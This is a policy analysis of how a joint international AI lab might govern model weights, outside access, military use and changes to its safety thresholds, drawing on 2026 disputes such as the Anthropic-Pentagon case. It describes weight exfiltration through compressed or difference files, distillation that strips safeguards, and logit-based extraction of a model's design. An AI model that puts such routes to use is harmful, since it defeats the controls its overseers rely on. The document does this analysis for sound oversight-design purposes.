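A clause that protects "the weights of the approved model" might not cover files that are almost as useful. Fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps most of the model's abilities. Compression can round each weight from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the file by three-quarters, often with little loss of quality. If the lab built its model on published weights, staff could also release only the differences. Where a published weight is 0.50 and the lab's is 0.53, the file would contain 0.03, and anyone could add that to the published weight to recover the lab's.

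Distillation needs only a model's outputs, not its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies hid behind resellers and shared subscriptions. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale and the breach of the American labs' terms. They want the labs to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

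China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the commerce ministry had already issued a flat denial while also arguing that everyone uses distillation (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

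The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released later. Other evidence supports the general accusation. Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese labs had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Just Security). That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to look like ordinary use. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 160 billion tokens, far too few to pretrain a frontier model but plenty to teach an existing one particular skills.

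A joint lab can treat its own distilled models as copies, but reserving decisions about weights won't stop outsiders from distilling a public model, so the lab has to rely on customer terms and monitoring for that. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails. When the Council approves a release, it should therefore assume that some of the model's skills will reappear elsewhere without the safeguards.

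### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights openly would end the dispute over national copies, because anyone could have one. Users could keep the model even if the lab closed or its host turned hostile, and small companies could build on it without paying for training. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) adds that open models allow rigorous testing by outsiders, and that premature restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the cloud computing that customers use to run them.

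If a lab withholds weights, users may also just switch to another supplier. DeepSeek published its V4 models in April under a very permissive licence. ORF Middle East describes them as part of a Chinese counter-offer while American companies were restricting access. A European lab that published nothing would leave more of this market to China.

The argument against publishing a model's weights is that it cannot be undone, even if someone discovers a year later that the model can help make a pathogen. Publication adds little risk if people can already download an equally dangerous model, but a great deal if this is the first open model with a dangerous ability. Before the Council votes, independent testers should therefore try to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, then compare the modified model with the most dangerous open one.

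Labs have options between keeping model weights secret and publishing them in full. *Position* (2025) proposes that labs release small "analog" versions of their frontier models after a delay, because findings about small models often carry over to large ones. A small model distilled from a dangerous one may keep some of the dangerous skills, so it needs the same test. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, would start with monitored access and move towards open weights only as the evidence supports it (SmarterX).

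### Wording that lets backups through

The clause below uses the definition of a covered model from the rule on dual-use experiments, which already includes distilled models.

1. A copy is any file from which someone could run a covered model, alone or combined with material available elsewhere. Saved, fine-tuned, compressed and encrypted versions all count.
2. Management may make copies and move them between sites on the Council's list. It must encrypt them in storage and transit, send the key separately and record every copy that it stores or moves.
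3. Management must obtain the Council's approval before it:
   - adds a site to the list or keeps copies at a site that changes owner;
   - gives anyone outside the lab, including a member government, a copy or the means to decrypt one;
   - publishes a copy.
4. If a site is in immediate danger, Management may move encrypted copies to any secure site in a member country. It must tell the Council within 24 hours and remove them within 30 days unless the Council approves the site.
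5. Paying for the lab, hosting it or leaving it gives no member a right to a copy.

| Act | Council approval? |
|---|---|
| Saving the weights every three hours during training | No |
| Moving an encrypted copy between listed sites in Finland and Italy | No |
| Storing a backup in a commercial data centre that is not on the list | Yes |
| Sending a ministry a compressed version "for evaluation" | Yes |
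| Publishing only the differences from an open model | Yes |

Item 2 relies on records, which a thief would not fill in. The lab can add a physical check by limiting how much data may leave each site without inspection. At 10 gigabytes a day, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take 100 days, or 50 if the thief first compressed them to half their size. A chat service that gave a million 1,000-token answers a day would send only about 4 gigabytes of text, well within the limit. A service that produced video would need a higher limit, or a separate site for that model.

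## Granting access to non-members, firms and researchers

A lab can let outsiders query a model, use it without its filters, train a private version or study its inner workings, all on the lab's own machines and without handing over the weights. A clause requiring approval for "external access" would apply equally to someone using the model to translate and someone testing its weapons capabilities, so the Council needs to distinguish grades of access.

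### Grades of access

| Grade | What the user can do | What the user can learn | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send tasks and read the answers | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | The user trains another model on the answers |
| Queries with safeguards reduced | Send the same tasks with filters and refusals off | The most harmful things the model can do | The user gets the harmful help |
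| Fine-tuning through an interface | Upload examples, on which the lab trains a private version | Whether a little training brings out hidden abilities | The private version no longer refuses anything |
| Inspection in a secure facility | Read the numbers the model computes while it answers | Why it gives an answer, and perhaps whether it recognises a test | The user learns how the lab designed it |

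*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, users see only the model's output, whether or not its safeguards are on. Grey-box access adds some internal data, and white-box access adds the rest of that data and the ability to fine-tune the model. Most outside evaluations are still black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

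Internal data can save a tester a lot of work. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who already has the answer's wording and can see the probability of each token can calculate how likely that wording is from a single pass through the model.

The same probabilities can reveal the model's design. Suppose a model condenses its state into 8,000 numbers before it scores 100,000 possible tokens. Its lists of scores can then vary in only 8,000 independent ways, and a patient user can work out that number. For reasons like this, Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of every operation and, when visitors must come in person, escorts and document rooms.

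### Why governments care who gets in

A foreign agency that can use a strong model without filters might find flaws in a member's software before the member does. Ordinary queries carry less risk, especially if similar models are already on sale elsewhere. Members also have a commercial interest in who gets access and when, since a Finnish shipping company whose taxes support the lab will complain if a Korean competitor gets the best model on the same day.

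But refusing access strains diplomatic relations, as the European Union's attempts to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, Britain was already testing it, while EU authorities had almost no information about it. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the European Commission asked for access for weeks without success. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission its cybersecurity model.

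Anthropic eventually invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but the US then issued its export order of 12 June. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had not yet led to access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). Britain asked Washington for an exemption and heard there was "zero chance", while French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, France's own AI company (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)). A joint lab that refuses access to a friendly government may likewise push that government towards a competitor.

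### The published rules

Forethought would decide non-members' access by country. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission, and has not carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. Under the main proposal, such countries would get "cheap restricted API access", meaning paid use of the lab's models through an interface. The draft treaty would only let them buy access to models the lab has opened up, and doesn't mention the price.

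Deciding a country's standing is a major decision, so it takes two-thirds of the votes, and the United States can block it with its 52%. The draft doesn't specify whether countries need a vote to gain standing or to lose it. In the first case, the United States alone could keep any country out, and in the second, it could protect any country, whatever that country had done. Deciding access by country is also crude. A hospital would lose the model because its country's army had hacked a member, while a criminal group in a country in good standing could sign up.

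The Centre for Future Generations proposes separate access rules for countries and organisations. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get only cloud-run products and non-sensitive research. A company from a full-member country could still lose access over "concerning ties" to a non-trusted government, while universities and businesses from non-member countries could join particular programmes under strict security. These rules are more useful to a drafter, although "concerning ties" could cover anything from state ownership to a bank loan.

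Its plan to license weights to qualified firms would give up control over copies of the weights. It would also let those firms decide who else got access, because they could sell applications and fine-tuning services to their own customers. A joint lab could instead serve the firms through its own interface and count their customers towards a cap.

### How Europe shares supercomputers

EuroHPC, a body through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers, already separates rules about types of user from decisions about individual users. Under the original 2021 EU regulation, its Governing Board sets the conditions for each type of user. Organisations in the EU, or in countries associated with certain EU programmes, are eligible for the EU's share of computing time. Organisations elsewhere need a decision from the Board.

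Expert reviewers then judge individual research projects. Commercial users pay market prices and can use at most 20% of the EU's time on each machine. The Board monitors use by country and type of user, and can move time between categories. More recent rules for industrial AI innovation allow up to 30% of EuroHPC's share, according to the ADR Association (2025).

Individual admission can still be slow. EuroHPC JU promises access within a month of each cut-off date, but the dates are about two months apart, so an applicant who just misses one may wait three months (*Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, 2025). For the largest projects, review alone takes six months (IT4Innovations, *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers*, 2025). A lab whose models go out of date within months should accept applications continuously.

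An AI lab has to check what applicants could do with the model as well as whether their research has scientific merit, because the lab supplies the dangerous ability itself. Supercomputer users, by contrast, bring their own programs.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could use its Mythos Preview model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had an equally capable one. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

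The White House opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). After weeks of talks with the government and others, the company announced on 2 June that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, once each met its security requirements. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

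A Council that voted on every organisation would have faced about 200 files in eight weeks. Most of the important choices were more general.

| Choice | Who should make it in a joint lab |
|---|---|
| Restricting the model to defenders of important software | The Council |
| Admitting about 50 organisations, then about 200 | The Council |
| Including organisations in non-member countries | The Council |
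| Admitting another government's cybersecurity agency | The Council |
| Setting minimum security requirements | The Council |
| Checking whether an applicant meets them | Management |
| Choosing between two similar software companies | Management |
| Setting prices and giving out free use | Management |

The selection criteria can favour some members over others. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. If a joint lab made that figure a requirement, the electricity grids of EFAI's seven countries would probably all fail it, because none of the countries has 100 million people. The Council's approval should therefore cover thresholds like this, even if they look technical.

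Anthropic has since moved towards admitting users by category. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model with the same weights as the public Fable 5.2 but different safeguards. Cybersecurity teams and life scientists can apply for access through separate verification programmes. The company expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need advanced cyber capabilities, too many to select individually.

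### Classes for the Council, individuals for Management

The clause below applies to outsiders who need a covered model before its release, or who need fewer safeguards or deeper access than the release plan allows. Defence ministries need separate rules.

1. The Council approves each class of user. The approval states the grade of access, the purpose, the security requirements, and the maximum number of organisations and people, including anyone who uses the model through another organisation's product. It replaces a release plan for those users.
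2. The Council keeps a list of excluded countries. Management may not admit an organisation that has its seat in one, or in which owners from excluded countries control more than 25% of the votes. An owner that controls a company controls all the votes that company holds.
3. Management admits organisations and named people who meet the conditions, within the caps. It may refuse an applicant only for a reason on a published list, and must give that reason in writing.
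4. Anyone who gets more than ordinary queries must pass an individual security check. Nationality alone is not a reason to refuse.
5. Management may suspend a user immediately. A panel of outside scientists, whom the Council appoints for fixed terms, hears appeals against refusals and suspensions and can overturn them.
6. Only the Council may admit a non-member government's agency or make an exception to item 2.

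The last sentence of item 4 avoids the main practical problem with the June export order, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. A lab can look up where an organisation has its seat much more easily than it can check the citizenship of every user.

The cap on people is needed because a university could register ten departments as ten organisations, or admit one professor who shares an account with 300 students. The restriction on purpose is harder to enforce, because a user with permission to repair software can also look for ways to attack it. The lab should therefore keep records of use and compare a sample of them with the purpose stated in the user's application.

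#### A university in a non-member state

Suppose a robotics group at a Brazilian university wants to fine-tune a model for farm machines. The Council has approved a class of up to 100 universities for this grade of access, and Brazil is not on the excluded list. Management checks the group's 12 members and admits them without a vote. Under EuroHPC's rules, the Board would have to decide, because Brazil is not an associated country. An exclusion list makes countries eligible unless they are named, which means fewer votes but makes it important to keep the list current.

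The university might also run a joint laboratory with a military institute in an excluded country. The university would still pass the test in item 2, although the institute could benefit from the access. Applicants should therefore disclose their partners on the application form, and the published reasons for refusal should include sharing access with an excluded organisation.

#### A member's firm with a foreign parent

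Suppose an investor in an excluded country owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 40% of a German machine maker. Multiplying the two shares gives 24%, just under the limit. But the investor controls the holding company, so it can direct 40% of the votes. Under the last sentence of item 2, the investor's share counts as 40%, and the machine maker is excluded.

Germany would probably object, since the firm employs Germans and pays German taxes. EU research programmes have a less drastic option. Innovation Bridge notes that Horizon Europe may attach conditions to the participation of organisations controlled by an ineligible country instead of restricting it. The Council could similarly allow ordinary queries from the firm's German offices but prohibit fine-tuning and deny accounts to the parent. Such an exception needs a vote because the other members share the risk while Germany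 gets most of the benefit.

#### An independent safety evaluator

A British evaluator might want to test an unreleased model with its filters off and inspect its internals. The earlier allowance for 200 testers would not help, because it covers only member countries and models that already meet the safety framework, and the evaluator needs to check whether the model meets it. The Council should therefore approve a class of evaluators before the lab finishes its first covered model.

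The approval should also guarantee evaluators enough time to test the model. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Twenty working days would let evaluators repeat tests and fix faulty ones, and would fit within a four-week review by the Council.

Management shouldn't choose these evaluators, since it could pick the most lenient. The panel in item 5 could choose them, while Management carries out the security checks. An evaluator that works for several labs may also unintentionally pass know-how between them. One precaution is a "clean team", whose members see confidential material but take no part in their employer's competitive decisions.

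### The risk to critical researchers

Researchers may object that political approval would shut out anyone likely to embarrass the lab. This fear is reasonable, because the governments on the Council have paid for the model and will not want researchers to find that it is unsafe. They could also add a country to the excluded list during an unrelated dispute, which would cut off all of that country's researchers at once.

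Leaving admission entirely to Management would not solve the problem, because Management has even more reason to avoid embarrassment. So far, companies that control access have mostly given black-box access, often for short periods. Under the clause, the Council never votes on individual researchers, and researchers can't be refused because of their opinions about the lab. The lab also shouldn't be able to veto publication. It could ask an evaluator to withhold the details of an unfixed flaw for a limited time, but not the conclusion that the model failed.

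Management could still fill the places with friendly applicants, so the panel should allocate perhaps a fifth of the research places itself, after reading proposals without the applicants' names. An appeal that can get a single researcher admitted is better protection than publishing refusal rates, which are weak evidence of bias when few critics apply. If Management normally admits 60% of applicants, there is a 6% chance that it would refuse three out of three critics without any bias. The chance of refusing ten out of ten is about one in 10,000, but few labs will have ten well-known critics applying in the same year.

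## Peaceful-purposes clauses and military use

The members' own armed forces and intelligence services need different rules from other users. Their governments pay for the lab and will want its models for defence, but other members may not want to share responsibility for how another country's army uses them. Forethought's draft treaty doesn't list military use among its nine major decisions, though the item on deployment might cover it. The draft also promises countries in good standing that AI won't be used to violate their sovereignty, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a violation has occurred.

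Older international bodies mostly dealt with the problem in a sentence or two, by limiting themselves to peaceful purposes.

### Four treaty clauses

| Agreement | Wording | What it tests | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN Convention, 1953 | "no concern with work for military requirements" | Why the organisation does the work | CERN's council, when it approves programmes |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1956 | Assistance must not "further any military purpose" | What the recipient does with the help | Inspectors report and the IAEA's board decides |
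| European Space Agency (ESA) Convention, 1975 | "exclusively peaceful purposes" | What the agency's projects are for | The member states together |
| Space Station agreement, 1998 | "peaceful purposes" | How a partner uses each part of the station | The partner that supplied the part |

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) is the strictest of the four, and other provisions support its military clause. CERN may only carry out listed activities, such as building particle accelerators, and must make its results generally available. A secret weapons project would break both rules. Amending the convention requires written acceptance from every member. An army can still use CERN's published results, because the clause restricts only CERN's own work. A frontier AI lab can't adopt the same duty to publish, because it would have to release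 its weights and any attacks it discovered.

The IAEA's clause restricts what recipients do with the agency's help. Such a restriction is easier to enforce for uranium than for software, because inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the amount with the records. Even for uranium, some military use is allowed. The standard inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection to power a submarine, as long as it doesn't use the material for explosives.

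The Space Station agreement lets each partner decide whether a use of its own element is peaceful. In letters accompanying the earlier 1988 version, the United States kept the right to use its elements for national security. This suits a station made of separate modules. But a partner can't use this right to stop others from using the station's shared resources, such as power. An AI model is more like the power supply than a module, because every member helped pay for the same weights.

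### Two readings of "peaceful"

"Peaceful" can mean non-military, which bars armed forces from using the technology at all, or non-aggressive, which lets them use it for anything short of unlawful attack. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 adopts the non-military meaning in Antarctica by banning "any measures of a military nature", though it lets soldiers support scientific research. In space, the United States has long preferred the non-aggressive meaning, which allows spy satellites.

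International law permits self-defence, so a country under attack could use an AI model to choose bombing targets and still call the use peaceful.

ESA shows that practice can change greatly without a change in the text. Its convention, as published by the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1981), limits cooperation to "exclusively peaceful purposes". Many people took this to mean ESA was a civilian agency, although it helped develop the Galileo navigation satellites, which include an encrypted service that armed forces can use. In November 2025 ESA (2025) announced a clear mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes", which it called a historic change. Slides from the ESA press conference quote a resolution about developing space systems "for security and defence". According to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025),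 the new programme will receive €1.35 billion over three years, about 6% of ESA's total funding. It will give governments detailed and frequent satellite images, which can be used to find flooded villages for rescuers or tanks for artillery.

Ministers reinterpreted the convention without amending it. This isn't necessarily improper, since they made the decision openly and treaty law allows the parties' agreed practice to influence what a text means. But the national parliaments that ratified the convention in the 1970s didn't vote on this reading. The founders of a joint lab should define "military use" in the statutes and require the same majority to reinterpret the definition as to amend it.

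ESA has members outside NATO, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, but they can decline to fund its optional programmes. EFAI's seven countries all belong to NATO, so they may find a non-military clause unnecessary. If Ireland joined later, it couldn't opt out of military work as easily as it can at ESA, because its money would help train the model that the other members' armies used.

### Why the clause is harder for AI

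Hospitals and armies can use the same model, often for the same request. A planner might ask for the fastest way to move 40 refrigerated lorries between ten towns. The lorries could be carrying vaccines or an invading army's rations, and no one could tell which from the model or the question.

Most evidence of military use is in the usage logs, which the army may control. Defensive and offensive cyber work also begin the same way. An engineer who asks a model to find flaws in a router may want to repair the ministry's own routers or break into someone else's. Compliance with a clause allowing only "defensive" research would therefore depend on what the engineer intended to do next.

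### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when a government demands unrestricted use of a model whose developer limits its use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

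In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude couldn't carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to comply. He threatened to exclude it as a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

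When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within about a week, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had stopped using Claude, although the dispute had nothing to do with their work. A joint lab should keep civilian and military service under separate agreements, so that a dispute over one doesn't interrupt the other.

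Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly in its favour, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the relevant law's definition of a supply chain risk, which involves sabotage by "an adversary". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

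In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided 2–1 on 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems. The court applied a different law, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The judges also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

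The rulings differ partly because the laws differ and partly because the courts emphasised different kinds of control. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or change a model after delivery. The Washington court focused more on what Anthropic had trained into the model beforehand. A developer without remote access may still supply a model that refuses an order.

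On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon may not return as a customer. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* in September that the Pentagon was already deploying military versions of frontier models.

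Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could not take the same form in Europe. EFAI could still face a similar one, because its member governments would be both owners and customers. Hegseth's main complaint was that a private company wanted a veto over military operations. That complaint would be harder to make about limits on military use that a member's own government had agreed to in the Council, so the Council, rather than Management, should set them.

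The dispute also shows the danger of deciding exceptions during an operation. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had expected the military to phone for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under fire can't wait for a company to answer, let alone seven governments. The Council should vote on a programme in advance and leave decisions about individual missions to the member.

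### Three designs

The founders could ban military use, require a Council vote on each military programme, or let each member decide for itself and report afterwards.

| Use | Flat ban | Vote on each programme | National discretion with reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planning | Stops mostly harmless work | Takes a vote for little benefit | Works in most cases |
| Finding flaws in a member's own networks | Protects a hospital's network but not the army's | Leaves flaws open during the review | Works if the member shares what it finds |
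| Intelligence analysis | May miss civilian spy agencies | Reveals secrets to the other members | Could let one member spy on another |
| Target selection | Prevents it | Gives the other members a say | The others find out after the attack |

The best argument for a flat ban on military use is that everyone understands it. Researchers who refuse to work on weapons could join the lab, and neutral countries could become members. But armies would get their AI elsewhere, perhaps from suppliers with fewer safeguards. Armed forces similarly set up their own satellite systems separately from Intelsat, as Forethought notes. The scope of a ban also depends on who counts as military. France's gendarmes and Italy's carabinieri belong to the armed forces but do ordinary police work, while many spies are civilians.

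Requiring a vote on every programme would overwhelm the Council. If each of EFAI's seven countries ran ten military AI programmes, ministers would have 70 files to study, and they can properly study only about a dozen a year.

Letting each government decide on military use fits the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state. The EU AI Act would not limit that use, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Forethought hopes that an international project would reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military applications, but national discretion would do little to achieve that.

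Target selection needs more control than the other uses because its mistakes kill people, whereas a mistake in a delivery schedule wastes fuel. Even a fairly accurate model can wrongly select many civilians. Suppose 100 of an area's 100,000 people are fighters. A model that identifies 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will list 90 fighters and 999 civilians.

### A clause based on function

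None of the three designs suits all four uses, but a clause can apply each design where it works:

1. Military use is any use of a covered model by or for armed forces, an intelligence service or their contractors. It includes passing the model's answers to another country's forces.
2. Members may use a covered model for logistics, translation, medical care and maintenance, and to find flaws in computer systems whose owners have agreed in writing. They report these uses to the Council every six months.
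3. The Council approves, once for each intelligence service, the kinds of analysis it may do. No approval may cover spying on another member.
4. The Council must approve each programme in which a model helps to choose a person, place or object to attack, or enters or disrupts a computer system without its owner's consent.
5. No member may let a covered model attack people without a human decision on that attack, or use one for mass surveillance of any member's population.
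6. A member that has invoked the mutual defence clause of NATO or the EU may start a programme under item 4 immediately. It must tell the Council within 24 hours, and the Council may stop the programme by majority vote.

If a tenth of the 70 programmes involved targets or break-ins, the Council would vote on seven of them and on one initial approval for each intelligence service.

Item 2 classifies cyber work by who owns the system, which an auditor can check, rather than by whether the work is defensive. But a flaw found in a ministry's router could still be used to attack anyone else with the same router. The rule on hazardous research results should therefore cover members' findings as well as the lab's.

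Logistics could also support an invasion, so the Council should be able to suspend a member's rights under item 2 by majority vote, without having to approve every delivery plan first.

Item 5 would still let an air-defence system shoot down a missile without waiting for a person, but not a crewed aircraft. Item 6 could cover more than an invasion, since France invoked the EU's clause after the Paris terrorist attacks of 2015. The Council therefore needs the power to stop a programme if a government stretches the exception.

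### Who decides doubtful cases

Most of the difficult cases will involve one use gradually becoming another. An intelligence service might ask a model to map a militia's supply network, and the resulting report might include the locations of 50 houses. Item 3 covers using the report to brief diplomats, but item 4 should apply if the service sends the locations to an air force looking for targets, even if the file is still called an intelligence report.

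A panel of three people with security clearances, such as a military lawyer, an AI engineer and a former judge, should classify a member's programme, rather than the member itself or management. The member would have an obvious reason to choose the easier route, and a decision by management would revive the complaint about unelected executives. The Council would appoint the panel for fixed terms, along with substitutes to replace any panellist whose own country's programme was under review. The panel would decide within five working days, and the stricter rule would apply until then. A member could appeal to the Council.

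The panel would need descriptions of programmes but not mission details. For example, it could put a gendarme's traffic investigations under item 2 and a gendarmerie unit's tracking of insurgents for the air force under item 4.

The panel would also need some access to the logs. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. In a joint lab, the panel's inspectors could read the scores on the military's own network and examine the highest-scoring prompts, since random checks alone would probably miss rare misuse.

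### Members with their own copy

The same clause should bind a member that holds its own copy of the weights, but it would be much harder to enforce. The California court found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it, and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. A government with the weights could also remove any refusals the lab had built in.

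The treaty should place the peaceful-purposes obligation on the member government itself, not only on the ministry that signs for the copy of the model. The obligation should cover every model derived from that copy and continue after the member leaves the lab. The member should also keep logs that the panel's inspectors can read, although these would not show its use of another copy on a machine without logs.

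The Council's main leverage would be its control over access to the next model. Developers replace a Claude model with a newly trained one instead of updating it like ordinary software, and the same would probably be true of a joint lab's models. A member that broke the rules could lose access to the replacement, but its old copy would keep working, so a government at war might accept that loss.

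Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that a host government may not need to hold an official copy, because it could order the lab to supply one. The treaty should prohibit members from requisitioning the lab's models, staff or computers. A government could still break that promise in an emergency, but it would be openly violating a treaty with its allies and could not present the seizure as an ordinary use of national law.

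## Changing the lab's safety thresholds and policies

The rules on hazardous experiments, internal use, weights and military programmes apply only to covered models, and a model can become covered by crossing a danger threshold in the lab's safety framework. Anyone who can raise that threshold can therefore exempt some models from all these rules.

Governments will still want a framework, because it saves them many votes. Suppose the Council approves a rule that if a model solves at least half the tasks in a hacking test, only vetted security teams may use it without filters. Management can then apply the rule to 40 requests for unfiltered access in a year without another vote. But if Management can also change "half" to "70%", it can lift the restriction on every model that scores between 50% and 70%.

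Neither of the two joint-lab proposals fully closes this gap. Under the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, the lab's leadership and a board of independent experts would draft the framework, and the member governments' representatives would approve it. The experts would then audit how the lab applies it. The blueprint has no rule for amendments, so the leadership could argue that replacing a test is part of applying the framework. Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to adopt the lab's scaling policy but doesn't specify whether changing it takes the same majority, so the United States could claim that a change is an ordinary decision and pass it alone. Either proposal could fix this by requiring the same majority for changes as for adoption.

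### How company frameworks have changed

The blueprint advises its lab to build on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has revised its framework seven times since the version the blueprint cites. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers every revision since the first version of September 2023. Anthropic doesn't label its changes as tighter or looser, so the labels in the last column are a judgement.

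| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; makes the threshold for models that can copy themselves a prompt for more tests; extends the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Both |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Both |
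| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires security against sophisticated insiders at the level called ASL-3 | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces a promise to hold back inadequately protected models with public goals; adds risk reports and outside review | Both |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defines a doubling of AI progress more exactly; confirms that the company may pause whenever it sees fit | Mostly clarified |
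| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the log |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; guarantees unredacted risk reports to 200 employees instead of all regular staff; requires the company to disclose that it has made redactions | Both |

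Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed only a footnote, and Anthropic called the change minor. The company reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Eight days later, it applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reasoning may well be right, but a Council would want to hear it before the standard took effect.

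The largest change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

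Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak because almost any safeguard would meet it if the other developer had none.

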